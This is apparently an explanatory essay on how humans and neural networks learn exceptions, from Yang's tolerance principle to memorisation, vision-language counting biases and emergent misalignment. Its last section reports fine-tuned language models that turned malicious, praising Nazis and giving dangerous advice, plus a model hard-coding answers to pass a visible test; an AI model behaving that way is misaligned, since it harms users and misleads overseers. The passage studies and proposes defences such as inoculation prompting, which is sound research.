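| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 21 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 144 | 14.4% |
| 5,000 | 587 | 11.7% |

Yang derives the limit from the time it takes to find a word's form in memory. Suppose a speaker has no rule and keeps all N forms in a list, with the most common first. Finding the i-th form takes i steps. Yang assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common word is 1/i as common as the first. Its share of all uses is then 1/(i·H), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Each word adds its share times its i steps, or 1/H, to the average search time, so the average over all N words is N/H steps.

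Now suppose the speaker has a rule and a list of only the e exceptions. A regular word takes e steps, because the speaker has to check the whole list before applying the rule. An exception takes e/h steps on average, where h is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/e. The overall average is

(e/N) · (e/h) + (1 − e/N) · e

For 100 words, a plain list takes 19.3 steps. A rule takes 17.1 steps with 20 exceptions and 23.3 with 30, so the break-even point is between 20 and 30 exceptions. Yang's limit of N / ln N approximates that point.

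In a sample of five million words of speech to children, Yang counted 1,022 verbs in the past tense, 127 of them irregular. The limit for that many verbs is 147 exceptions, so -ed qualifies as a rule. But the irregular verbs are so common that children learn many of them first, and -ed doesn't qualify until a child knows enough regular verbs. Yang thinks this is why children say "went" before they start saying "goed".

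The same test can lead a child to abandon a rule. Children sometimes say "I said them no" or "I delivered you pizzas", on the model of "I gave them a book". Among the 40 most common verbs for causing someone to have something, 10 do not appear in this construction, which is just within the limit of 10.8. Among the top 50, 16 do not, which exceeds the limit of 12.8. A child who keeps learning verbs will therefore drop the rule and memorise which verbs allow the construction, without needing to be corrected.

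A rule can also persist when it applies to only a minority of words. German has five plural endings, and fewer than 10% of nouns take -s, but Germans add it to names and borrowed words. Marcus saw this as evidence that a default need not be common. Yang (2023) explains in *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle* how a learner could find such a default. Suppose 20 out of 50 words follow one pattern, 20 follow a second and 10 follow a third. No pattern can be the rule for all 50, because a rule for that many words can have at most 12 exceptions. But if gender or sound distinguishes the first two groups, the learner can make a local rule for each and use the third pattern as the default for the rest. In *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021), a computer program carries out this search.

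Some experimental evidence supports a sharp limit on exceptions. Shi and Emond played 16 sentences in an artificial language to 14-month-old infants. The limit for 16 items is 5.77, and the infants learned a word-order rule when five sentences broke it but not when six did. The result matches the limit closely, though other rules of thumb, such as requiring two thirds of the sentences to fit, would also separate the two cases.

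Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022), in *Intolerant Data*, found a much poorer match in recordings of eight children. They counted the verbs each child had used up to the first overregularisation. By then the child must have learned the rule, so the number of exceptions should have been within the limit. This was true only of Peter, who had used 67 irregular verbs out of 424, with a limit of 70.1. Eve had used 36 out of 93, with a limit of 20.5. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings may have missed much of each child's vocabulary. Rare verbs are the most likely to be missed and are mostly regular, so the true proportion of exceptions was probably lower.

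Their objection to the derivation is harder to answer. The time a search takes depends on which words are exceptions as well as how many there are, but Yang's formula uses only the number. Adam had used 306 verbs, and the 62 irregular ones accounted for 54% of the uses. Yang's formula gives about 52 steps with the rule and 49 with a plain list. If we give the irregular verbs their actual share of the uses, the search with the rule takes only about 36 steps. That is faster than Yang's 49 for a plain list, but slower than the 34 that Ma and colleagues calculated for one from Adam's actual word frequencies. The idea that learners weigh how much exceptions slow them down may well be right even if N / ln N is not the correct limit.

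Neural networks do not seem to have such a limit. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, trained many copies of a small language model called BabyBERTa on a rule like the one the infants had learned. Each training sentence had three made-up words (ABC) followed by the same words in a new order, which was BAC in most sentences and ACB in the exceptions. As the proportion of exceptions rose, the model's preference for BAC over an unseen order weakened gradually, with no significant drop at Yang's limit. The result was similar for a simpler rule, that a string of 16 digits should start with 1.

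Repetition also helped the model, although only different items count in Yang's principle. With 4,000 sentences, BabyBERTa learned nothing from four passes through the data but a good deal from ten. People may be more like networks here than Yang's principle implies. In *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology*, Jarosz and colleagues report three experiments with artificial plurals in which both the number of different words and the number of repetitions helped people extend a pattern.

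### Photographs that turn up only once

A child hears "went" many times, but a training set may contain only one photograph of a particular kind, such as a bird from an odd angle. Large networks often memorise the labels of such photographs individually. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a network may have to do this to be as accurate as possible, even though memorising one photograph seems useless for recognising others.

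A learner memorises an example, in Feldman's sense, if it gives the right label after training with that example but probably wouldn't after training without it. We can measure this as the difference between two probabilities:

P(right label after training with the example) − P(right label after training without it)

An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero because the network would recognise it from training on the other cat photographs, while an unusual one may score close to 1.

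The argument depends on there being many rare kinds of photograph. Suppose there are 10,000, each making up one photograph in 100,000, for a total of 10% of all photographs. In a training set of 100,000, about 3,700 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and about as many will not appear at all, which the network can do nothing about. The kinds that appeared once will make up 3.7% of future photographs. If the network's general rule gets them wrong, ignoring every lone example lowers accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Training cannot distinguish the lone examples whose kinds will return from the rest, so the network does best to memorise them all.

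The displayed rube was one exception in a billion, so it hardly affected the average. Each unusual photograph is also rare, but unusual photographs as a group are common. The most irregular verbs in a language are individually among its most frequent words, so English speakers would soon notice if someone forgot "went", whereas a network might forget one unusual photograph without anyone noticing.

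Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the argument in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Retraining a network without each example in turn would take far too long, so they trained many networks on random parts of the data and compared those trained with a given example to those trained without it. When they removed the examples with high memorisation scores and trained new networks, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of examples at random. As the argument predicts, some memorised photographs also greatly improved accuracy on similar-looking photographs in the test set.

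A learner can memorise "go" as a single case because the same verb recurs, although learning either "sing" or "ring" does seem to help with the other. A network never sees exactly the same photograph again, so a memorised photograph helps only with the few new ones that the network represents as similar.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a network can combine rare features it has memorised separately. For example, a network that has seen one odd way of writing 4 and one odd way of writing 7 might be able to read a 47 that contains both. Memorising n such features could then help with many more than n cases. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) finds it unclear how far the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to typical datasets.

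### A rare exception or a wrong label

Feldman's argument works best when nearly all the labels are correct. If a photograph looks like a dog but has the label "wolf", it may show an unusual wolf, or someone may have mislabelled it. Either way, the network has to memorise the photograph to fit its label. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, concludes that we can't tell a useful rare example from a mislabelled one if we measure only how much training on each example changes the network's answer for that same example. The useful example also helps the network classify at least one other photograph, but we can observe this only if we have another photograph of the same kind.

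A second example makes it much easier to tell a true exception from a wrong label. Suppose one rare kind in 100 is a true exception to the network's rule, and one label in 100 is wrong. If a kind has one example and its label breaks the rule, the kind is equally likely to be a true exception or an ordinary kind with a wrong label. If it has two examples and both labels break the rule, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a true exception, because an ordinary kind would need two wrong labels. This assumes that mistakes are independent. If the same person labelled both photographs and cannot recognise a wolf, the second label adds much less evidence.

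In the factory calculation, one or two odd labels were enough to teach the machine about display cases, but the calculation assumed that such labels were rare. If 1% of a million labels are wrong, the machine gets 10,000 odd labels, most of which need no new clause. A learner that treats them all as mistakes will lose the true exceptions. Networks tend to learn the mistakes along with the exceptions, according to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), because memorising both reduces training error.

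Children can tell exceptions from errors more easily than a network can, because adults accidentally say "goed" only about once in 25,000 opportunities and children hear "went" from many people. A child who waits for a form to recur can ignore nearly all slips and still learn the irregular verbs that matter. When a network has only one photograph of an unusual case, there is no second example to confirm the label, so someone may have to check it. Checking one photograph takes little effort, but the checker must be able to recognize the unusual case, and the original labeller may have lacked that ability.

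### What a smaller network forgets

Engineers often compress a trained network so that it needs less memory and computation. They may prune it by removing many of its connections, or quantise it by storing its numbers less precisely. Networks can lose a large share of their connections with almost no change in average accuracy, which might suggest that those connections did nothing useful.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compares the answers of pruned and unpruned image classifiers to find the photographs on which they disagree most. These photographs were harder for both networks and people to classify. Pruning particularly reduced accuracy on the less frequent cases, and the damage from heavy pruning was more uneven than the damage from the quantisation methods tested.

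Losing these cases barely changes average accuracy because they are rare. Feldman and Zhang expected compression to cause this kind of damage, since it is likely to reduce a network's ability to memorise, and groups with few examples depend on memorisation the most.

This resembles an adult forgetting "strove" and saying "strived". A rule supported by thousands of examples can survive the loss of many connections, but a memory based on a single example may not. The resemblance is only partly established, because if two networks disagree, compression changed an answer, but the new answer didn't necessarily come from the default rule. Some of the photographs may have been so blurred or ambiguous that a small disturbance changed the answer.

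The experiments also used image classifiers from 2019, and the damage may be different in large language models, which engineers now routinely compress. Developers can still compare the original and compressed versions of these models by running the same inputs through both and inspecting the ones on which they disagree, even without correct labels. But this can reveal a forgotten exception only if the inputs include it, which a random sample probably won't.

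## Animals with the wrong number of legs

Memorising rare training examples does not help with an exception that has never come up before, such as a picture of a dog with five legs. The default rule that dogs have four legs gives the wrong answer, even though anyone who looks at the picture can count the legs.

Researchers have used pictures like this to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Typically, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, a small network converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model produces the answer. The language model was also trained on many statements that dogs have four legs, so its answer can come from the picture or from that training. For an ordinary dog, both give the same answer, so we can't tell which one the model used.

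### Three-legged birds and altered illusions

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered familiar things in seven ways and asked five models simple questions about them. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. For the animal task, an image generator added a leg to 23 birds and 68 mammals, and the researchers kept only pictures in which all the legs were clear. The models answered every question about ordinary animals correctly but counted the altered animals' legs correctly only 2.12% of the time.

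| Task | Alteration | Correct answers | Usual answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Logos of cars and shoes | A changed element, such as an extra stripe | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces at the start of a game | One piece missing or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2% | 93% |
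| Optical illusions | Half changed so that the right answer reverses | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

The "usual answer" for the grids comes from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no model could have learned them in training, but the models still often gave the number that fit the surrounding cells.

The illusions are familiar ones with one condition changed. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles look unequal because of the circles around them, but the textbook answer is that they are the same size. In the altered version, their sizes really do differ. GPT-4.1 got 92% of the original illusions right and 5% of the altered ones. A model that ignored the picture and gave the same answer to both versions would have scores adding up to 100%, and GPT-4.1's add up to 97%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the altered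 illusions (66%) than on the originals (43%), so not every model favored the textbook answer.

People also rely on the usual number when they have too little time to count. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 volunteers. Those who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds counted the legs of altered animals correctly half the time, and gave the usual number about a third of the time. With two seconds, volunteers were right 94% of the time. The models had no such time limit, but when they were shown both an altered animal and the original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, they correctly said no for only 12% of the pairs.

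### Rabbits with four ears

Some of these tasks, such as counting the lines on a Go board, are hard even without a misleading default, so a wrong answer may just be a miscount. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) therefore kept most of the numbers small in *CounterCount*. They used an image generator to make an ordinary picture of something familiar and then change the number of one part, giving a rabbit four ears or a car six wheels. They checked every picture by hand and ended up with 554 pairs, covering 379 subjects from parrots to the Starbucks logo.

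They then asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, how many of that part each subject had, with four numbers to choose from. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, which is thought to be much smaller than the leading commercial models, scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

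People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. These figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because each answer is the majority vote of 25 volunteers who had passed a counting test. Six of the ten pictures in that test were altered, so the volunteers knew to expect altered pictures. But that knowledge can't explain most of the gap between people and models, since explicitly warning the models raised their average only to 53.8%.

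### A default or a poor count

On altered pictures, the models gave the usual number 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time, so the usual number made up 77% of their errors. Each question offered the right number, the usual number and two others, so picking among the wrong options at random would have produced the usual number in about 33% of errors. The usual number still made up about 74% of errors when the models had to supply a number themselves, so its presence among the options does not explain why they gave it.

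Poor counting could also explain this pattern, because a model that misses one leg of a five-legged dog also answers four. Pictures with parts removed are more informative. Missing a leg cannot turn three legs into four, so the extra leg must have come from what the model learned about the usual number. The models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

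Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an added one. An added leg occupies some of the picture, which is evidence against the usual number, whereas a missing leg leaves only background. Models may also learn from ordinary photographs to fill in missing parts. Suppose a leg is hidden in one dog photograph in ten, and one dog in a thousand has lost a leg. Then about 99% of the photographs that show three legs are of dogs with four, so "four" is usually the right answer to "How many legs does this dog have?" A fifth leg probably has no comparable explanation, except perhaps that it belongs to a second dog standing behind the first.

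Poor counting causes some of the errors. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. But accuracy was also low when the right answer was zero or one, which should be the easiest numbers to count. Most of the pictures with those answers had parts removed.

The models gave the usual number for 73% of altered insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of altered houses. The reason may be that houses vary in how many chimneys they have, while healthy insects all have six legs. If so, the models learned to rely on the picture for features whose number varied in training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because national flags don't vary either, and the models got 78% of the altered flags right.

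### Four ways to weaken the default

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to find out what triggers the default. Replacing "this parrot" with "this animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the parrot in the picture is enough. They also tried four changes that should make a model rely more on the picture. The table gives their average effects on altered pictures, in percentage points.

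| Change | Models tested | Rise in correct answers | Fall in usual answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Strengthen attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Blurring makes the animal harder to recognise but leaves its legs sharp enough to count. It can't hide the animal completely, because a feathered leg clearly belongs to a bird. When Vo and colleagues went further and removed the background or cropped the picture, accuracy across their seven tasks rose from 17% to 38%. Both results suggest that recognising the scene contributes to the error.

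The warning said that counts might be unrealistic and that models should count only what was visible. This direct instruction had surprisingly little effect. Vo and colleagues also found that similar instructions raised accuracy by only two or three points.

For the attention test, the researchers changed how the models used the picture while processing it. A language model of this kind has many components called attention heads, each of which gives every part of the input a weight. The weights add up to 1, and parts with larger weights have more influence on what the head passes on. Adding log α to a part's score before the model calculates the weights multiplies that part's share by α, relative to everything else. If the ears had 10% of a head's attention, setting α to 3 would raise this to

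(3 × 0.10) / (3 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 25%

The researchers did this only in the 5% to 10% of heads that already focused most on the counted parts, and in some versions they also made those heads ignore the rest of the picture. They tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best one. Using any one of those settings for every model would therefore have gained at most 3.3 points, though untested settings might have done better.

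### What the attention test shows

The attention test suggests that the number of legs or ears can be an outweighed feature, meaning that a model represents it but the default rule has more influence on the answer. The test added nothing to the image, so the models that now answered correctly must already have represented something about the extra or missing part, which had too little influence before. But the models did have some help, because people had drawn boxes around the altered parts to show where to look.

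The attention test corrected only about one wrong answer in 15. We would expect this if the default answer wins by a wide margin on most pictures. Suppose "four" leads "five" by 0.2 points for one dog and by 3 points for another. A push of 0.5 points towards "five" corrects only the first answer. But a push would also fail if the model had never worked out that there were five legs, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

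A model can attend to the right parts of a picture and still miscount them. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35% more attention when it answered correctly, although this may be partly because some pictures are easier. But Vo and colleagues describe a model from the same family that attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four".

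They also tested whether a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, represents the number of legs internally. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives only the model's internal numbers, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. Guessing would give 50% in the table below.

| Where the answer comes from | Four or five legs | Four or five plain rectangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the image encoder | 95% | 99% |
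| Probe after the connecting network | 91% | 98% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 50% | 66% |

The last layer still contained the information about the legs, but the model output "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detected.

This is the best evidence here that a model can represent a feature and still not act on it. However, an image generator produced the five-legged mammals by editing ordinary pictures, so the probe might have learned to recognise traces of the editing as well as the extra leg. The rectangles don't have this problem, and the probe did even better on them.

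However, the model also struggles to use a count when no default interferes. It got only 66% of the rectangles right, although the probe could read the number almost perfectly. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with black stones on a Go board. A model trained on boards with up to 49 stones could not count larger numbers in pictures, though it could count that high in text, and a probe could still recover the right number from its internal state. No familiar number of stones could have misled it, so a model can represent a feature and fail to use it even when nothing outweighs that feature.

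To show that a default outweighed the feature, we need to know what the model answered instead. The probe shows that LLaVA-OneVision had the information, and the 99% shows that "four" replaced it. CounterCount has the same kind of error evidence for many more models, but no probe to show how much of the information each model represented.

Some models may have both problems. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the animal's usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 0.2% to 8%. Most of its answers were now other wrong numbers. GPT-4.1 improved from 10% to 61% with the same help, which looks more like an outweighed feature. But 68 of the 91 animals had five legs, so always answering "five" would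 have scored 75%.

### Stronger models and more reasoning

Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in their main tests, and neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 is its developer's most capable model. The best systems may therefore do better than these results suggest. Larger models have not reliably done better than smaller ones. Accuracy on CounterCount's altered pictures rose with size in most families of open models, but Vo and colleagues found that the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models gave the usual answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the smaller one.

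Newer models have improved unevenly. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but altered animals' legs only 5% of the time. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight more recent models on 300 pairs of pictures, 100 of them about counting. On multiple-choice counting questions, GPT-5.4 fell from 90% on ordinary pictures to 48% on altered ones, while a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 80% to 79%. Only 9 of Gemini's 21 errors on the altered pictures gave the usual number, compared with about 7 expected if it had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

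So at least one strong model, Gemini, shows little sign of the default when counting, although its score dropped by 12 points on pictures with unusual relations, such as a mouse hunting a cat. The comparison is also flawed because some of the questions suit only the altered picture. One asks what is unusual about a pair of hands, even when both hands have five fingers. Such questions may have lowered Gemini's score on ordinary pictures and made the drop look smaller.

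Chen and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen3-VL, one designed to reason at length and one not, at four sizes. The reasoning version scored 8 to 17 percentage points higher on the altered pictures, a larger gain than in CounterCount. But even the largest reasoning version scored only 58% on them, compared with 94% on ordinary pictures. On some of Vo and colleagues' questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined.

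Reasoning may fail because a model can describe a picture to fit the number it expects. In *BaseRSI* (2026), a base model took a five-legged wolf for a normal dog in all ten runs, listing two hind legs and two front ones. It counted five when given an enlarged view, which represented the legs with 910 units of image data instead of 36. Among the closed models, GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five" in all three of its runs, while the others answered "four" in all 18 of theirs. One picture can't establish how often this happens, but it suggests that some apparent defaults to four begin with too coarse a view of the legs. Higher resolution helped much less in Vo and colleagues' tests, where tripling it raised accuracy from 15% to 18%.

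We also don't know how often any of these models would make such mistakes with real photographs. The altered animals came from image generators, which also tend to draw the usual version of things. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings, the generator often drew four. The tests therefore include only alterations that a generator could draw. Real three-legged dogs are also less strange than five-headed giraffes, and the models' training data probably includes some. Chen and colleagues say this failure would matter in medical imaging and quality inspection, where the purpose is often to find something abnormal.

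### Making the model count

One remedy is to make the answer depend on the parts in the picture. Moondream-2B, a very small model, has a counting mode that outputs the position of each leg, and Vo and colleagues took the number of positions as its answer. This count was correct for 74% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B, which can choose whether to point, was right 90% of the time when it pointed. Telling ordinary models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.8%, so models seem to need training in pointing, not just an instruction to do it.

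Another remedy is to train on examples in which the number varies. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen2.5-VL models on simple computer drawings of birds and four-legged animals, labelled with their leg counts. Both models had scored 0% on Vo and colleagues' altered animals, and after this training they scored between 22% and 35%. The drawings looked nothing like the test pictures, so the models had learned something more general than the appearance of particular pictures. But they improved less, and less consistently, on the other altered objects. A developer who wants a model to notice an extra stripe on a shoe may also have to train it on stripes.

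## Fine-tuned language models that turn a narrow lesson into a general one

A model fine-tuned on special cases can extend what it learns from them to everything else. This is the reverse of the earlier cases, in which a system learned a rule from ordinary examples and then met an exception.

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a small set of requests and answers. It adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that those answers become more probable. Companies use it to teach a model a house style or a specialised task. The examples cover only that task, so they do not show what the model should do with other requests.

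### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without warning the user. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or hostile to people. The model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although nothing like this appeared in the fine-tuning examples.

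Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two control sets.

| Training set | What the user asks for | Code in the answer | Broad misalignment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure | Yes |
| Secure | Help with the same tasks | Secure | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a stated, legitimate purpose | Insecure | No |

The secure set shows that fine-tuning on code is harmless in itself. The educational set is more informative because it has the same answers as the insecure set and differs only in the requests. In one request, the user teaches a course on secure coding and needs flawed code to show the students. Betley and colleagues suggested that slipping flawed code to an unsuspecting user implies bad intent, while giving it to a teacher does not, and that a model trained on the insecure set learns the intent along with the code.

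The user wants code in every example of the insecure set, so this is a constant feature in the sense used for the sorting machine. "Plant security holes in code" and "harm the user" therefore fit all 6,000 examples equally well. The feature still had some effect on the model, though. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, recall that misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions contained cues from the coding examples.

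### A penalty for changing elsewhere

Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that a narrow lesson can be harder for a model to learn than a general one, even though it covers less. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports produced broad misalignment more reliably than fine-tuning on insecure code, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), by the same group, examines whether a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned in other ways.

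It could, but they had to force it to. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. They added a penalty for changed behaviour on other subjects, which gives a loss of the form

L(θ) = L_medical(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀)

Here θ denotes the parameters of the model in training, and θ₀ those of the original model. L_medical is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on text about other subjects, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If λ is zero, the training is ordinary fine-tuning.

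The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities, p and q, is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all possible next words. It is zero when the two sets agree. Suppose that at some point in an answer about gardening, the original model gives a safe next word a probability of 90% and a harmful one 10%, while the new model gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The new model can avoid this penalty only by returning to the original probabilities, but its medical answers can still change.

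Training with the penalty produced a model that gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally. So the model tracks the subject of a question, such as medicine or gardening, and can behave differently depending on it, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make it do so.

The penalty's effect depends a good deal on which examples it is computed on. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a similar formula but computed D on the training examples. This also prevented broad misalignment, but the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour well, and it struggled with a harmless arithmetic task that required it to depart from its earlier behaviour.

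### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions on efficiency and stability. They measured efficiency by how low a loss each solution reached on the medical examples for a given size of change to the parameters, and stability by how much the loss rose when they disturbed each solution slightly. The general solution did better on both. The narrow model was also hard to keep narrow. As Kaczér and colleagues note, the misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty.

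A general change to a model can be smaller than a narrow one, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose the tendency to give harmful medical answers is 3g + m, where g is a change to something the model uses for every subject and m is a change to something it uses only for medicine. Training has to raise this tendency to 2, and the size of the total change is √(g² + m²). Changing m alone requires a change of size 2. The smallest change that works is g = 0.6 and m = 0.2, which has a size of about 0.63. The harmful tendency on all other subjects is then 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, almost as high as for medicine. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is the same as in the insecure code experiment, where the behaviour appeared everywhere and was somewhat stronger near the training examples.

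This is a version of the preference for simple rules in which simplicity is measured by the size of the parameter change rather than the length of the rule. I would not rely on it too heavily, because studies that varied how much the parameters could change have produced conflicting results.

 *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, which I take up next, is one of them.

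LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that confines the changes to a few directions, and its rank is the number of those directions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on insecure code, broad misalignment fell close to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 64. That fits the efficiency account, since a higher rank gives the model more capacity to learn the narrow solution. But *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares five models and finds that the rate of a behaviour inside the training domain predicts the rate outside it, and that this relationship is much the same whatever the rank. Weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero, made little difference either. If small changes favoured the general lesson, stronger weight decay should have favoured it more.

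### Old bird names

The general lesson need not be harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer requests for a bird species with nineteenth-century names that have since fallen out of use. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

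Here too, a narrow rule ("use old names for birds") and a general one ("answer as someone in the nineteenth century would") both fit every example. Old bird names are good evidence that a text is old, because they would mostly have appeared with other signs of the period in the model's earlier training. Someone who found a letter full of them would also guess that its writer had never used a telephone. That guess is reasonable for a letter, but a developer who wanted a historical bird guide would be surprised when the model brought up the telegraph.

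### Lost safeguards or nearby prompts

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a rival explanation of emergent misalignment, arguing that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, so that old bad behaviour resurfaces. Kaczér and colleagues mention some support for this: fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause misalignment, though far less of it. But erosion doesn't easily explain the bird result, because a model with weakened safeguards has no particular reason to bring up the telegraph. It also doesn't easily explain the result with the educational set, in which the model learns to produce the same insecure code but its safeguards mostly survive.

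Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose instead that the behaviour spreads to whatever the model represents as similar to the training examples. They took 822 prompts from real conversations and measured how far each lay from the centre of the training prompts in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, they had GPT-5.4 score the answers for evil from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, so answers to closer prompts tended to score higher for evil. For the original models, it was −0.07. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation across individual prompts is probably weaker.

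The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also dispute that fine-tuning simply gives a model an evil character, because models they instructed to be evil were evil at every distance, with no consistent trend.

The general solution a model learns may differ between training sets. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different bad data shared an internal direction of misalignment, and that removing this direction reduced misalignment. But Li and colleagues later got mixed results with a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, whose misalignment rate was 4.5%. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, while removing a direction found in a model fine-tuned on insecure code instead raised it to 15.3%.

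Closeness predicts where a behaviour will spread but doesn't explain which behaviour spreads. Fine-tuning on the same code leads to praise for Nazis when the code answers an ordinary coding request, but not when it answers the teacher's request. To explain that difference, we still need something like Betley and colleagues' point about intent.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If a reason for the insecure code keeps a model from becoming malicious, developers could supply a reason on purpose. In inoculation prompting, which two groups published in October 2025, developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

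In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the technique on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Fine-tuning on these normally teaches a model to do both. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still replied in English once the instruction was removed. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure code examples, and broad misalignment almost disappeared. The same sentence also worked for examples that merely expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning on those examples otherwise causes some misalignment too.

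In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on other problems. In one, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from examples in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score and every other review had a low one. When the model was instructed during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance, it kept most of the accuracy it otherwise lost when this pattern was reversed. In another, a model learned from programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. When it was instructed during training to write code that passes only that test, it learned to write correct programs more often and to hard-code answers less often.

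### Does the instruction work as a distinguishing feature?

The instruction to be evil appears in every training example, so it is a constant feature. With it, the model can learn "write insecure code when told to be evil" instead of "be harmful", but the sorting machine ignored its constant feature because the shorter rule fit just as well. If a constant feature were enough to keep the lesson narrow, any instruction repeated in every example should work. Tan and colleagues tested this on insecure code with four system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation.

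| Instruction during training | Describes the bad behaviour? | Prevented broad misalignment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is malicious and evil | Yes | Yes |
| The model's code often has subtle errors | Yes | Yes |
| The model writes code for users | No | No |
| A meaningless string of characters | No | No |

All four mark the training examples equally well, but only the ones that explain the behaviour work. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as one telling the model not to write C#, did much worse.

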